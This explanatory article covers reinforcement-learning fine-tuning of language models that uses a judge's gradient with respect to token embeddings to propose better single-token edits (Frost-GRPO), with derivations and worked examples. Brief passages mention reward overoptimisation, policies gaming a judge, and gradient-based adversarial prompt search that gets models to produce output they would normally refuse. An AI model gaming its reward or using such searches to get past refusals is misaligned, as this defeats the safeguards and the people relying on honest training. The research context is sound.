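# Using reward gradients to propose alternative samples when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning

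## What does ordinary training learn from a reward, and which rewards could tell it more?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use the method to make models follow instructions, fit human preferences and improve at mathematics and programming. The reward may come from a network trained on people's preferences, a second language model acting as a judge, or a program that compares the answer with a key.

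Training normally uses only the reward's numerical value. When a neural network computes the reward, training can also use the reward's gradient with respect to the text, which describes how the score would change if the text were slightly different. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used this gradient to find answers that a model had not written but might have, and trained the model on those that scored better. Frost training is named after Robert Frost, who wrote "The Road Not Taken". Whether it improves on ordinary training depends on how much ordinary training already learns from a reward, and on which rewards have a usable gradient.

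### Sampling, scoring and updating

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a closed list called the vocabulary. A fixed piece of software, the tokenizer, cuts text into these tokens. Each token has an ID number, which the network first looks up in a table with one row per token. The row is a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. Everything the network does after the lookup is smooth arithmetic, so a small change in an embedding produces a small change in the output. However, tokens can't be changed by small amounts, because points between embeddings, such as the one halfway between "rain" and "trees", need not correspond to any token.

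The model in training is the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it writes a completion $y=(y_1,\dots,y_L)$ one token at a time, and draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole completion is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

Training adjusts the policy's weights, $\theta$, to raise $J(\theta)$, the average of the reward $R(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ and completions $y$. There are far too many possible completions to compute this average exactly, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. Training therefore works from samples, in a loop that Lambert lays out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy generates completions, the scorer scores them, and the optimiser updates the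 weights. The loop often repeats for thousands of batches or more.

The basic rule for the step is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For a single prompt, the average reward is a sum over completions, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

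The second equality uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make completion $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The derivation never differentiates $R$, because a fixed piece of text has the same score whatever the policy's weights are. REINFORCE therefore works with any scorer, including a human, but it uses only the score and nothing inside the scorer.

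Estimates of this kind are noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all completions sum to one and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is therefore zero. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the samples themselves. The policy writes $K$ completions to the same prompt, they receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, and the advantage of completion $k$ is

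$$A_k=r_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i$$

Suppose four completions score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives the success an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. The update makes the success more likely and the failures less likely.

The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Lambert explains that this introduces a bias by enlarging the advantages on prompts where nearly all the completions are right or nearly all are wrong, but those prompts include the hard ones where a lone success is worth learning from. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Han and Hu show that Dr. GRPO differs only by a constant factor, $(K-1)/K$, from an older method in which each completion's baseline is the mean reward of the others.

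*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that if the reward arrives only at the end, every token in a completion has the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler. Mishra et al. also trained a model of the Nemotron-4B class on school mathematics problems and found that the completions in a group pushed the weights in roughly two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight members. The model still learned faster with larger groups, which they attribute to better estimates of those directions. The finding about directions comes from one model and one dataset, but the equal credit within a completion holds for any model.

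### When every completion scores the same

Both formulas use the reward only through its values at completions the policy has sampled. If those values are all equal, every advantage is zero and so is the update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage zero over zero, which implementations set to zero by convention, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. The full version of GRPO also clips its updates to keep a single batch from moving the policy too far, but clipping doesn't change an update that is already zero. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that, in this case, the part of the loss that depends on the reward has zero gradient at every setting of the weights. This leaves only the separate penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the set-up has one.

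With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens on every prompt that is too easy or too hard for the policy. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews the usual fixes. DAPO detects such groups and samples again, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP builds substitute advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. These methods save computing time or still produce some update, but none of them gets information from the scorer about which text would have done better.

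*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses how many times training must query the reward when a simplified, linear language model gets 1 for the single right answer to each prompt and 0 for anything else. The number of queries grows with $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. A model that guesses evenly among $m$ tokens at each of $L$ positions has $\alpha=m^{-L}$, so the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The paper proves that no other algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, but a reward that checks the answer after each token does avoid it. The theorem applies to 0-or-1 scores for finished answers. It does not cover rewards with gradients or rule out graded scores, which can improve a policy gradually. Still, it gives a clear reason to want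 a reward that provides more information than one number per completion.

### Rewards that a gradient can pass through

A reward has a gradient with respect to a completion's token embeddings when every step from the embeddings to the reward is differentiable. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) explains how this applies to a scoring network. The network takes a list of tokens but immediately converts each one to an embedding, so the reward can be treated as a function $R(e_1,\dots,e_L)$ of $L$ vectors, which need not be rows of the embedding table. A single backward pass, the reverse run through the network that all neural-network training relies on, computes the derivative with respect to every $e_j$, giving one vector per token instead of one number per completion.

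The most familiar reward of this sort is the score from a reward model. Developers usually build one by giving a language model a single numerical output and training it on pairs of answers to give the higher score to the answer people preferred. Computing the score from the embeddings involves no random draws or jumps, so the score has a gradient with respect to them. But the model is a learned imitation of human preference, and following its gradient too far can raise the score without improving the text (overoptimisation).

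A judge, by contrast, is a general language model that receives the prompt, the completion and a question about the completion. It has no output built for scoring. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses judges in a typical way. The judge assesses whether the completion meets some criterion, for instance one drawn up for a medical answer, and replies with a single token, True or False. The usual reward is a fixed weight if the reply is True and zero otherwise. This reward has no gradient because the judge samples its reply at random, and sampling a discrete token is not differentiable. But before sampling, the judge computes a probability for each possible reply, and the logarithm of that probability is a smooth function of the completion's embeddings. The log-probability is also a finer measure. If a judge gives True a probability of 0.55 for one completion and 0.95 for another,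 it will often give the same reply to both, but the log-probabilities are −0.60 and −0.05 nats. The judge in *Grad2Reward* is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method needs no stronger model.

A one-word verdict is a very short text, and the same idea works for longer ones. The reward can be the log-probability that a judge gives to any fixed text, once the completion stands in front of it. This is the core of Cross-Entropy Games, which Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, first proposed as a way to measure what models can do. The later definition in Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, starts from the cross-entropy of a text $s$ after a context $c$ under a judge $J$:

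$$\mathrm{xent}_J(s\mid c)=-\sum_i\log p_J(s_i\mid c,s_{<i})$$

A judge's cross-entropy on a text is high when the judge assigns the text low probability. The reward in a Cross-Entropy Game is a sum of such terms, each with a plus or minus sign. Many tasks fit this form. In reverse prompting, the policy must find a short prefix that makes a given passage likely, which is a kind of summary. In distillation, the reward is higher for text that is likely under a teacher model and unlikely under the policy itself. In a chess game, the reward can be the difference between a judge's cross-entropies for "white is winning" and "black is winning".

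Infilling is the game in which Renard and colleagues tested their method. The policy sees the beginning $b$ and the end $z$ of a story and writes a bridge $y$ between them. Its reward is

$$R(y)=\log p_J(y\mid b)+\log p_J(z\mid b,y)$$

The first term favours a bridge that follows naturally from the beginning, and the second favours one that makes the given ending expected. There is no answer key, and two different bridges will almost never score exactly the same. Groups of equal scores still occur, because a policy can write the same thing every time. After training with GRPO on this task, Renard and colleagues drew eight completions for each of 30 prompts, and in 19 of the 30 groups all eight had the same score. For a story that begins "I live in Astoria, Oregon," the policy copied the beginning back eight times, scoring −198.982 nats each time. Such a group produces no reward-driven update.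 The judge's gradient at that completion is generally not zero, and it carries information about which changes to the copied words would raise the score.

The other example that bears on the question is Reinforcement Learning as a Pretraining Objective, or RLP. Here the policy reads a stretch of ordinary text, writes out some reasoning, and then predicts the next token $x_t$. According to Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, the reward for a piece of reasoning $c$ is the gain in log-probability that it brings:

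$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The second term comes from a slowly updated average of the same model, which predicts the token without any reasoning. The log-probability is smooth in the embeddings of the reasoning $c$, so the reward has a gradient with respect to them, but RLP does not use it. As is often the case with differentiable rewards, the training method uses only the reward's value, which it treats as a constant in a group-relative update like GRPO's.

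When a judge gives a token a very small probability, the logarithm is a large negative number with a lot of noise, and a policy can learn to exploit that noise. Hongler and colleagues therefore suggest putting a floor under the probabilities. If the floor is hard, a token's term in the reward is constant wherever its probability is below the floor, so it contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Where the chain of derivatives breaks

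Many common rewards allow none of this. *SCOPE-RL* writes the exact-match reward as $\mathbf{1}[\hat a(y)=a]$, which is 1 if the answer extracted from the completion equals the reference answer and 0 if not. The comparison is a step function, flat on either side of a jump. Smoothing the step would not be enough, because the extraction before it works on characters and does not take embeddings as input.

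Unit tests, the small programs that check whether a piece of code does its job, break the chain of derivatives between the text and the reward even more thoroughly. The training software must turn the tokens back into characters and pass them to a compiler or interpreter, which can't process an embedding halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign. The number of tests passed can serve as a graded reward, which helps to separate the completions in a group, but a graded reward, such as a score from 0 to 100, may well have no derivative with respect to the text.

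Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict are a less obvious case, since every part of them is a neural network. The trouble lies in the sampling. If $s$ is the judge's reasoning, the probability of a favourable verdict is

$$p_J(\text{True}\mid y)=\sum_s p_J(s\mid y)\,p_J(\text{True}\mid y,s)$$

The sum runs over every text the judge could have written, and it is a smooth function of the completion's embeddings. In practice the judge writes only one or a few of these texts. With the text held fixed, a backward pass can still compute the gradient of the last factor, but this gradient leaves out how a changed completion would have changed the judge's reasoning. If the judge writes "the second step contains an error" and bases its verdict on that sentence, repairing the second step may barely change the verdict's probability while the sentence stays fixed. Applying REINFORCE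 to the judge's own samples could estimate the missing part, but it would require many more samples and the estimate would be noisy.

The backward pass that computes a reward gradient also requires the scorer's weights, so developers can't get a gradient from a judge they can reach only through a company's API, even if the underlying network is differentiable.

Some non-differentiable rewards have a differentiable stand-in. *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, which Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced before RLP, sets nearly the same task, to reason about a passage and predict how it continues, but gives a reward of 1 only if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation. RLP instead uses the log-probability of the true token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reported that RLP, their method, came out nearly 4% ahead. The methods also differ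 in other ways, such as how they choose the tokens to train on, and neither uses the reward's gradient, so the result is at most evidence for graded rewards, not for or against using gradients. The same replacement would work for a mathematics problem with a known answer, where the reward would be the log-probability that a judge gives to that answer after reading the completion. This reward would measure how strongly the judge expects the right answer rather than whether the policy reached it, and a policy could raise it by means other than sound reasoning.

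### Matching the policy's tokens to the scorer's

Ordinary training works even if the policy and the scorer have different vocabularies. The software decodes the completion into plain text, and the scorer splits that text with its own tokenizer and returns a number. Using the gradient token by token requires the policy and the scorer to share a vocabulary. The derivative $\nabla_{e_j}R$ is a vector in the scorer's embedding space, and judging a possible replacement token means comparing that vector with the token's row in the scorer's embedding table. If ID 5,000 is " town" for the policy and a closing bracket for the scorer, the calculation runs without an error message, but the result is worthless.

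The simplest solution is to take both models from one family. Renard and colleagues use Qwen3-14B as both policy and judge. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pair a Qwen3 policy with a Qwen3-based reward model, and a Llama 3.1 policy with a Llama 3.1-based one. They also check that the token IDs and special tokens match. A shared vocabulary is not enough, because the policy and the reward model wrap the same completion in different conversational templates. The tenth token of the completion may be the fortieth token of one model's input and the sixtieth of the other's, so the software has to map positions as well as IDs. Where it finds no reliable match, Hu and colleagues keep the token's ordinary GRPO training weight.

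A partial match between vocabularies can be enough for some purposes. Tejaswi and colleagues worked with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its vocabulary overlaps by about 45% with that of a Qwen3 reward model and by about 55% with that of a Llama 3.2 one. They gave the unmatched tokens an embedding of zero, so only matched tokens contributed to the gradient. Guidance by the gradient still beat picking the best of several unguided samples. In training, the gains reached 0.52 points of reward, compared with 0.90 on the same prompts for Dream-7B, a model with no such mismatch. The models differ in more than their tokenizers, so the mismatch may explain only part of the gap.

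### Two gradients that are easy to confuse

REINFORCE and GRPO compute a gradient with respect to the policy's weights, whereas the reward gradient that Frost Training uses is taken with respect to the text. The two gradients come from different networks and have different shapes.

| | Gradient with respect to the weights | Gradient with respect to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity differentiated | Log-probability of the completion under the policy | Reward of the completion |
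| Variables | The policy's weights | The embeddings of the completion's tokens, in the scorer |
| Backward pass runs through | The policy | The judge or reward model, with its weights frozen |
| Result | One number per weight | One vector per token |
| Use | Changes the policy | Indicates which changes to the text would raise the score |

The implementation by Hu and colleagues runs one backward pass through the reward model, stores what it needs from the vectors at the token positions, and discards the rest before the policy's update begins.

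Backpropagation can't run from the reward through the text into the policy's weights, because the policy samples each token at random, and a sampled token, like a judge's sampled verdict, has no gradient. A straight-through estimator works around this by giving the scorer the real token on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, acting as though the scorer had received the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The resulting gradient reaches the weights, but it is the gradient for an input the scorer never received. Frost Training uses the text gradient only to choose other completions to score, and still updates the weights with GRPO, so it doesn't need a gradient through the sampling step. To choose those completions, it has to turn the text gradient into a ranking of actual tokens, but the gradient's direction will almost never lead exactly to one.

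## How does one backward pass estimate the reward of every single-token change?

Possible replacement tokens can be ranked by the estimated change in reward from switching to each one. This estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the new token's embedding and the current token's. It assumes that the reward keeps changing at its present rate all the way from the current embedding to the new one.

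### From a list of tokens to a smooth function

Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ the length of an embedding. The scorer's embedding table is then a matrix $W$ with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and row $W_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. A one-hot vector $o_v$ has $V$ entries, all of them 0 except for a 1 in place $v$. Multiplying it by the table picks out one row:

$$W^\top o_v=W_v$$

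Looking up a token's row in the embedding matrix gives the same embedding as multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the matrix. Only the multiplication has a derivative, because a row number must be an integer while the vector's entries can take any value. The product can therefore also be a point between embeddings. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses this identity to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model.

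The reward is therefore a smooth function that training happens to evaluate only at isolated points. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, observed that a great many functions of discrete data are like this, including standard models in physics and statistics, and used their gradients to speed up random sampling. For a completion $y$, write $y^{j\to v}$ for the copy with token $v$ at position $j$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent at one point, gives

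$$R(y^{j\to v})\approx R(y)+(W_v-W_{y_j})\cdot\nabla_{e_j}R(y)$$

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Some papers take the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector instead, which gives the same estimates. *TaylorGAN* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows by the chain rule that this gradient is $W\,\nabla_{e_j}R$, which has one entry per vocabulary token. The estimated change in reward is the entry for the new token minus the entry for the old one.

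This derivation doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. As Grathwohl and colleagues note, many smooth functions agree at the isolated points and differ in between. For example, $x$ and $x^2$ are equal at 0 and at 1, but at 0 their slopes are 1 and 0. The slope of $x$ therefore predicts its value at 1 correctly, while the slope of $x^2$ predicts no change. In sampling, one can sometimes choose between such functions, and Grathwohl and colleagues' theory favours the one whose gradient changes most slowly. With a judge one can't choose, because its behaviour between embeddings is a by-product of training on real tokens.

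### Counting the changes and the cost

One backward pass is enough for all $K$ completions because the software can differentiate the sum of their rewards. Each completion's embeddings affect only that completion's reward, so the sum's gradient with respect to them is the gradient of that reward. The pass yields $K\times L$ gradient vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $G$. The product $WG$ then contains $W_v\cdot\nabla_{e_j}R$ for every token at every position of every completion. Subtracting the current token's entry from each column and adding the completion's reward gives the estimated reward of every single-token change.

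With 8 completions of 8 tokens each and a vocabulary of 150,000, the product has $8\times8\times150{,}000=9.6$ million entries. All of them describe a real change except the 64 for the tokens already in place. This vocabulary size is realistic, since the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 151,643 regular tokens. According to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), the embedding table of the newer Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows, and a table that large would raise the count to 15.9 million.

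Computing these rewards exactly would take a separate run of the scorer for each change, or 9.6 million forward passes. The estimates need only the 8 forward passes that training makes anyway, one backward pass over the batch, and the matrix product. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a backward pass computes the derivative of a single output with respect to all inputs using less than 6 times the operations needed to evaluate the function, and typically 2 to 3 times, however many inputs there are. In a timing test with 50 inputs, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the function, whereas varying the inputs one at a time took nearly 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

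The matrix product adds little computation. With embeddings of 5,120 numbers, it takes about 49 billion multiplications. In the infilling experiments, the judge reads 80 tokens for each completion (8 of beginning, 8 of bridge and 64 of ending). A judge with 14 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight and token, so a forward pass over 8 completions takes about 9 trillion. By this count, the matrix product is about half a percent of a forward pass. Most of the computation in the backward pass comes from carrying the derivatives back through all the judge's layers, which takes about as much as another forward pass. That is still very little for 9.6 million estimates. Renard and colleagues also say the backward pass takes little computation, but they attribute most of it to the matrix product, which this count contradicts.

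### A worked example, and how it goes wrong

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), and the reward gradient there is (0.5, 2). Two tokens could replace the current one. Suppose the true change in reward equals the gradient's linear estimate minus half the squared distance moved.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.8, 0.3) | (−1, 2) |
| Step from the current token | (−0.2, 0.3) | (−2, 2) |
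| Estimated change in reward | −0.1 + 0.6 = +0.5 | −1 + 4 = +3 |
| Half the squared distance | 0.065 | 4 |
| True change in reward | +0.435 | −1 |

The estimate is much higher for B than for A, but A improves the completion and B makes it worse. The gradient is exact at (1, 0), so a small step towards B would raise the reward. Going three eighths of the way would gain about 0.56, more than A does. But no token lies at that point, and the reward drops below its starting value before the step reaches B.

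Lin and colleagues show that the error is at most $\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert W_v-W_{y_j}\rVert^2$, where $M$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, so it can grow with the square of the distance between the embeddings. In the example, $M$ is 1 and the error reaches this limit. The estimated gain grows in proportion to the distance in any given direction, so the top of a ranking will tend to contain distant tokens, for which the estimate is least trustworthy. Grathwohl and colleagues proved a related guarantee for their sampler. Its efficiency per step is at least $e^{-MD^2/2}$ times that of a sampler using exact differences, where $D$ is the longest allowed step, although the bound has a further term in one of their two measures of efficiency. For a weakly coupled model of magnetic spins this factor is 0.67, but it shrinks very quickly as steps get longer or the function more curved.

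Lin and colleagues, who train a text generator against a network that learns to distinguish its sentences from human ones, reduce the influence of distant tokens by multiplying each estimate by a weight that falls with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2\Lambda^2}$. With their default $\Lambda$ of 0.5, token A would get a weight of 0.77 and token B about one ten-millionth, before normalisation. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) instead put several random tokens in the position, compute a gradient at each, and average the resulting estimates. They conjecture that the average describes the whole range of tokens better than a tangent at the current one, and averaging worked better in their tests.

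The most common safeguard is to compute the exact reward of a few top-ranked tokens. This would catch the error in B's estimate, but it would still miss A if tokens like B filled the list. How often that happens depends on the scorer and the text. Cardoso and colleagues found that the estimate was noisy, but that its top-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

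### The new token's own probability

When the reward includes the log-probability of the completion itself, the gradient misses part of the effect of changing a token. Each token of an infilled bridge affects the reward both as context for everything after it and through the probability the judge assigns to it. The gradient captures only the first effect, because the token's embedding is used only as context.

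Let $S_j(e)$ be the judge's log-probability for all the text after position $j$, when the vector $e$ stands at that position. The tokens before $j$ keep their probabilities, since the judge reads from left to right. The exact change in the infilling reward is therefore

$$R(y^{j\to v})-R(y)=\log\frac{p_J(v\mid b,y_{<j})}{p_J(y_j\mid b,y_{<j})}+S_j(W_v)-S_j(W_{y_j})$$

The gradient with respect to $e_j$ is the gradient of $S_j$ alone, so the Taylor estimate applies to the last two terms:

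$$R(y^{j\to v})-R(y)\approx\log\frac{p_J(v\mid b,y_{<j})}{p_J(y_j\mid b,y_{<j})}+(W_v-W_{y_j})\cdot\nabla_{e_j}R(y)$$

The change in the logarithm can be computed exactly for all 150,000 candidates without another pass. When the judge scored the original bridge, it computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary at position $j$, given the text before it, so we can look up the new token's probability in place of the old one's.

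Leaving out the change in the token's own log probability can flip the sign of a candidate's estimate. Suppose the judge gives the current token a probability of 0.2 and the new one 0.0002, and the gradient estimate is that the new token will make the ending 4 nats more likely. The new token itself is less likely by $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, so the full estimate is a loss of 2.9 nats, while the gradient part alone gives a gain of 4.

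Jones and colleagues ran into the problem while searching for pairs of prompts and outputs that reveal unwanted behaviour in language models. Their objective includes the model's log-probability for the output, and its gradient at the output's last token is zero because no later token depends on that token. The gradient alone therefore can't be used to tell which last tokens the model would find likely. They add the exact term to fix this, and report that their search finds more examples of the target behaviour than earlier methods. Their search also averages over random starting tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much the exact term contributes.

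In the infilling game, the last token of the bridge has a useful gradient because the 64 tokens of the ending come after it. In the distillation game, where the reward compares two models' log-probabilities for the completion, the last token has no useful gradient. Other rewards, such as a reward model's score, a judge's one-word verdict, or the log-probability of a fixed passage after a summary, don't need the extra term because they depend on the completion only as context.

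Renard and colleagues include the term in their general formula but left it out of the estimates in their experiments to show what the gradient could do without it. This assumes that the judge finds every replacement as likely as the token it replaces, which is badly wrong for most of the vocabulary. A filter on the policy's own probabilities removes many implausible tokens before the ranking, and the exact scores that decide whether a candidate enters training do include the term. But the ranking itself is cruder than it had to be, since the judge's forward pass had already computed the missing numbers. Renard and colleagues list adding the term as future work.

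### From misleading classifiers to writing prompts

The estimate comes from work on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that sorted news stories into four subjects by reading them one character at a time. They represented a change of character as a vector with −1 for the old character and +1 for the new one. They could then estimate how much the change would increase the classifier's error by subtracting the old character's entry in the gradient from the new one's. One backward pass gave the gradient for every possible change, so they didn't have to try each one. In a story about Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's answer from World, with 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95%.

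To combine several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute a new gradient after each one. Adding up the estimates from a single gradient would miss how the changes affect each other. If a completion contains "New York", replacing only "New" with "Los" or only "York" with "Angeles" probably makes it worse, but making both changes may make it better. Frost Training avoids this problem by changing only one token in each candidate, but it therefore can't find such improvements in a single step.

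Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried replacing whole words to mislead a classifier of film reviews. To preserve each review's meaning, they required the embeddings of the old and new words to have a cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) above 0.8. In the worked example, this rule would allow token A, whose similarity to the current token is 0.94, and reject token B, whose similarity is −0.45. This rule and others on grammar were so restrictive that the researchers misled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

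*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to find out what models know rather than to break them. It added a few extra tokens to every input of a task so that BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in blanks, would put the right answer in the blank. At each step, it used the gradient to rank all possible replacements for one of the extra tokens, then scored a short list exactly and picked the best. Ranking the vocabulary takes no more multiplications than the model's usual final step of scoring every token as the next prediction. With these prompts, RoBERTa judged 91.4% of film reviews correctly without any change to its weights, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

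The best prompt had the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. Nonsensical text hardly matters when probing a model's knowledge, because nobody has to read the prompt, but it would matter a good deal in training, where the policy learns to write whatever text the search finds. Researchers have since used the same estimate in adversarial prompt search to find strings of tokens that get a model to produce output it would normally refuse.

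More recently, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimate to reward models to measure how much each token contributed to a score. It estimates how the score would change if a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaced each token, so it needs one number per position instead of one per vocabulary entry. Hu and colleagues compare each possible token with the average embedding under the policy's probabilities. At a single position, the point of comparison doesn't affect the ranking because it shifts every token's number by the same amount, so *AutoPrompt* leaves it out and ranks by $W_v\cdot\nabla_{e_j}\log p$ alone. Renard and colleagues' candidates come from different positions in different completions, so they have to subtract the current token's entry and add the parent's reward to put all 9.6 million on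 one scale.

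## How are the estimates turned into training samples?

Frost-GRPO, the form of Frost Training that Renard and colleagues tested, adds one stage to GRPO between scoring the completions and updating the policy. In this stage, the software uses the estimates to pick a handful of single-token changes and scores each changed completion exactly. Changed completions that score higher than the original replace it in the group, and the update then proceeds as in GRPO.

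### One training step

For each prompt, a step runs as follows.

1. The policy writes $K$ completions, the parents. The software saves the probability that the policy gave to every vocabulary token at every position, because step 4 needs these numbers.
2. The judge scores each parent. Ordinary GRPO would now go straight to the advantages.
3. A backward pass through the judge yields the gradient at every token of every parent, and from it the estimated reward of every single-token change.
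4. The probability gate discards every change whose new token had a probability of $10^{-4}$ or less under the policy. This restricts the search to tokens that the policy might have written itself.
5. From the changes that remain, across all the parents together, the software keeps the $D$ with the highest estimated rewards. These are the candidates. Renard and colleagues call $D$ the discovery budget, since it sets how many changes the judge has to score.
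6. The judge scores the $D$ candidates exactly, because an estimate can be badly wrong.
7. Each parent gives way to its best candidate if that candidate's exact score is strictly higher. Otherwise the parent stays, so a wrong estimate costs some computing time but never puts a worse completion into the group.
8. The software subtracts the new group's mean from each score to get the advantages, and updates the policy.

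In training, Renard and colleagues set $D=K$. With 8 parents of 8 tokens, the judge therefore scores 8 candidates out of 9.6 million possible changes. The loss for the new group $y_1^*,\dots,y_K^*$ is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\log\pi_\theta(y_k^*\mid x)$$

plus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They don't divide by the standard deviation or clip the updates. Since candidates replace parents instead of joining them, the group stays at $K$ completions, and the policy's share of the update costs the same as in GRPO with the same $K$. The policy did not sample the accepted candidates, which makes the update biased.

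Step 5 ranks the changes by estimated reward, not estimated gain. A change that would add 5 nats to a completion at −190 has an estimate of −185, so it ranks below a change that would add nothing to a completion at −180. Changes to the best completions therefore tend to take up most of the budget. A single position with a large gradient can also use up much of it, because many different tokens at that position then have high estimates. Renard and colleagues give this as the reason few parents receive a successful change even when $D$ is large. A quota for each parent would spread the budget more evenly, but none of the four selection rules they compared includes one.

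### A group of four

Suppose $K$ and $D$ are both 4, and the parents score −180, −184, −190 and −186 nats. After the gate, the four highest estimates are for two changes to the first completion, one to the third and one to the fourth.

| Parent | Parent's score | Candidate's estimated score | Candidate's exact score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −180 | −172 | −176 | Replaces the parent |
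| First | −180 | −174 | −183 | Rejected |
| Third | −190 | −175 | −181 | Replaces the parent |
| Fourth | −186 | −177 | −189 | Rejected |

All four estimates are too high, as expected when selecting the highest of many noisy estimates, but two of the candidates are real improvements. The second completion has no candidate because its best change had an estimate of −179, which was too low to be among the top four. The advantages change as follows.

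| Completion | Score before | Advantage before | Score after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −180 | +5 | −176 | +5.75 |
| Second | −184 | +1 | −184 | −2.25 |
| Third | −190 | −5 | −181 | +0.75 |
| Fourth | −186 | −1 | −186 | −4.25 |
| Mean | −185 | 0 | −181.75 | 0 |

The second completion has the same text and score as before, but its advantage falls from +1 to −2.25 because the two accepted candidates gained 4 and 9 nats, which raised the mean by 13/4, or 3.25. Frost-GRPO therefore makes this completion less likely, whereas GRPO would have made it more likely. In general, a gain of $g$ raises the changed completion's advantage by $g(1-1/K)$ and lowers every other advantage by $g/K$. A few large improvements can therefore cause the update to make completions less likely even if they were above average for the policy.

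The third completion's advantage goes from −5 to +0.75. As Mishra and colleagues showed, GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so the change of sign affects more than the new token. If the completion has eight tokens, the candidate shares seven with its parent. GRPO would have made all seven less likely, and Frost-GRPO makes them slightly more likely, although the improvement came from replacing the other one. The tokens before the replaced one have the same context as in the parent, so the update to their probabilities reverses direction. The parent is no longer in the group, so it can't provide the contrast that would have isolated the new token's contribution.

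The extra stage would be most useful when all the completions score the same, because GRPO then learns nothing from the group. If one of eight tied completions gained 8 nats, the mean would rise by 1, and the advantages would be +7 for the changed completion and −1 for each of the others. But the published algorithm doesn't create this difference when the eight completions are copies of one text, as in the example about Astoria. Copies have the same score, gradient and token probabilities, so every change appears eight times with the same estimate. With a budget of eight, the algorithm selects the change with the highest estimate once for each copy. It then replaces either all the copies with the same new text or none of them, and in both cases the advantages are zero.

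Rounding differences might break the tie, and treating identical completions as one parent would avoid the problem. As published, the method can't reliably rescue a policy that has already collapsed onto a single text, so it has to work by preventing the collapse. In Renard and colleagues' sample of 30 prompts, no group from the policy trained with Frost-GRPO had eight equal scores.

### What the probability gate does

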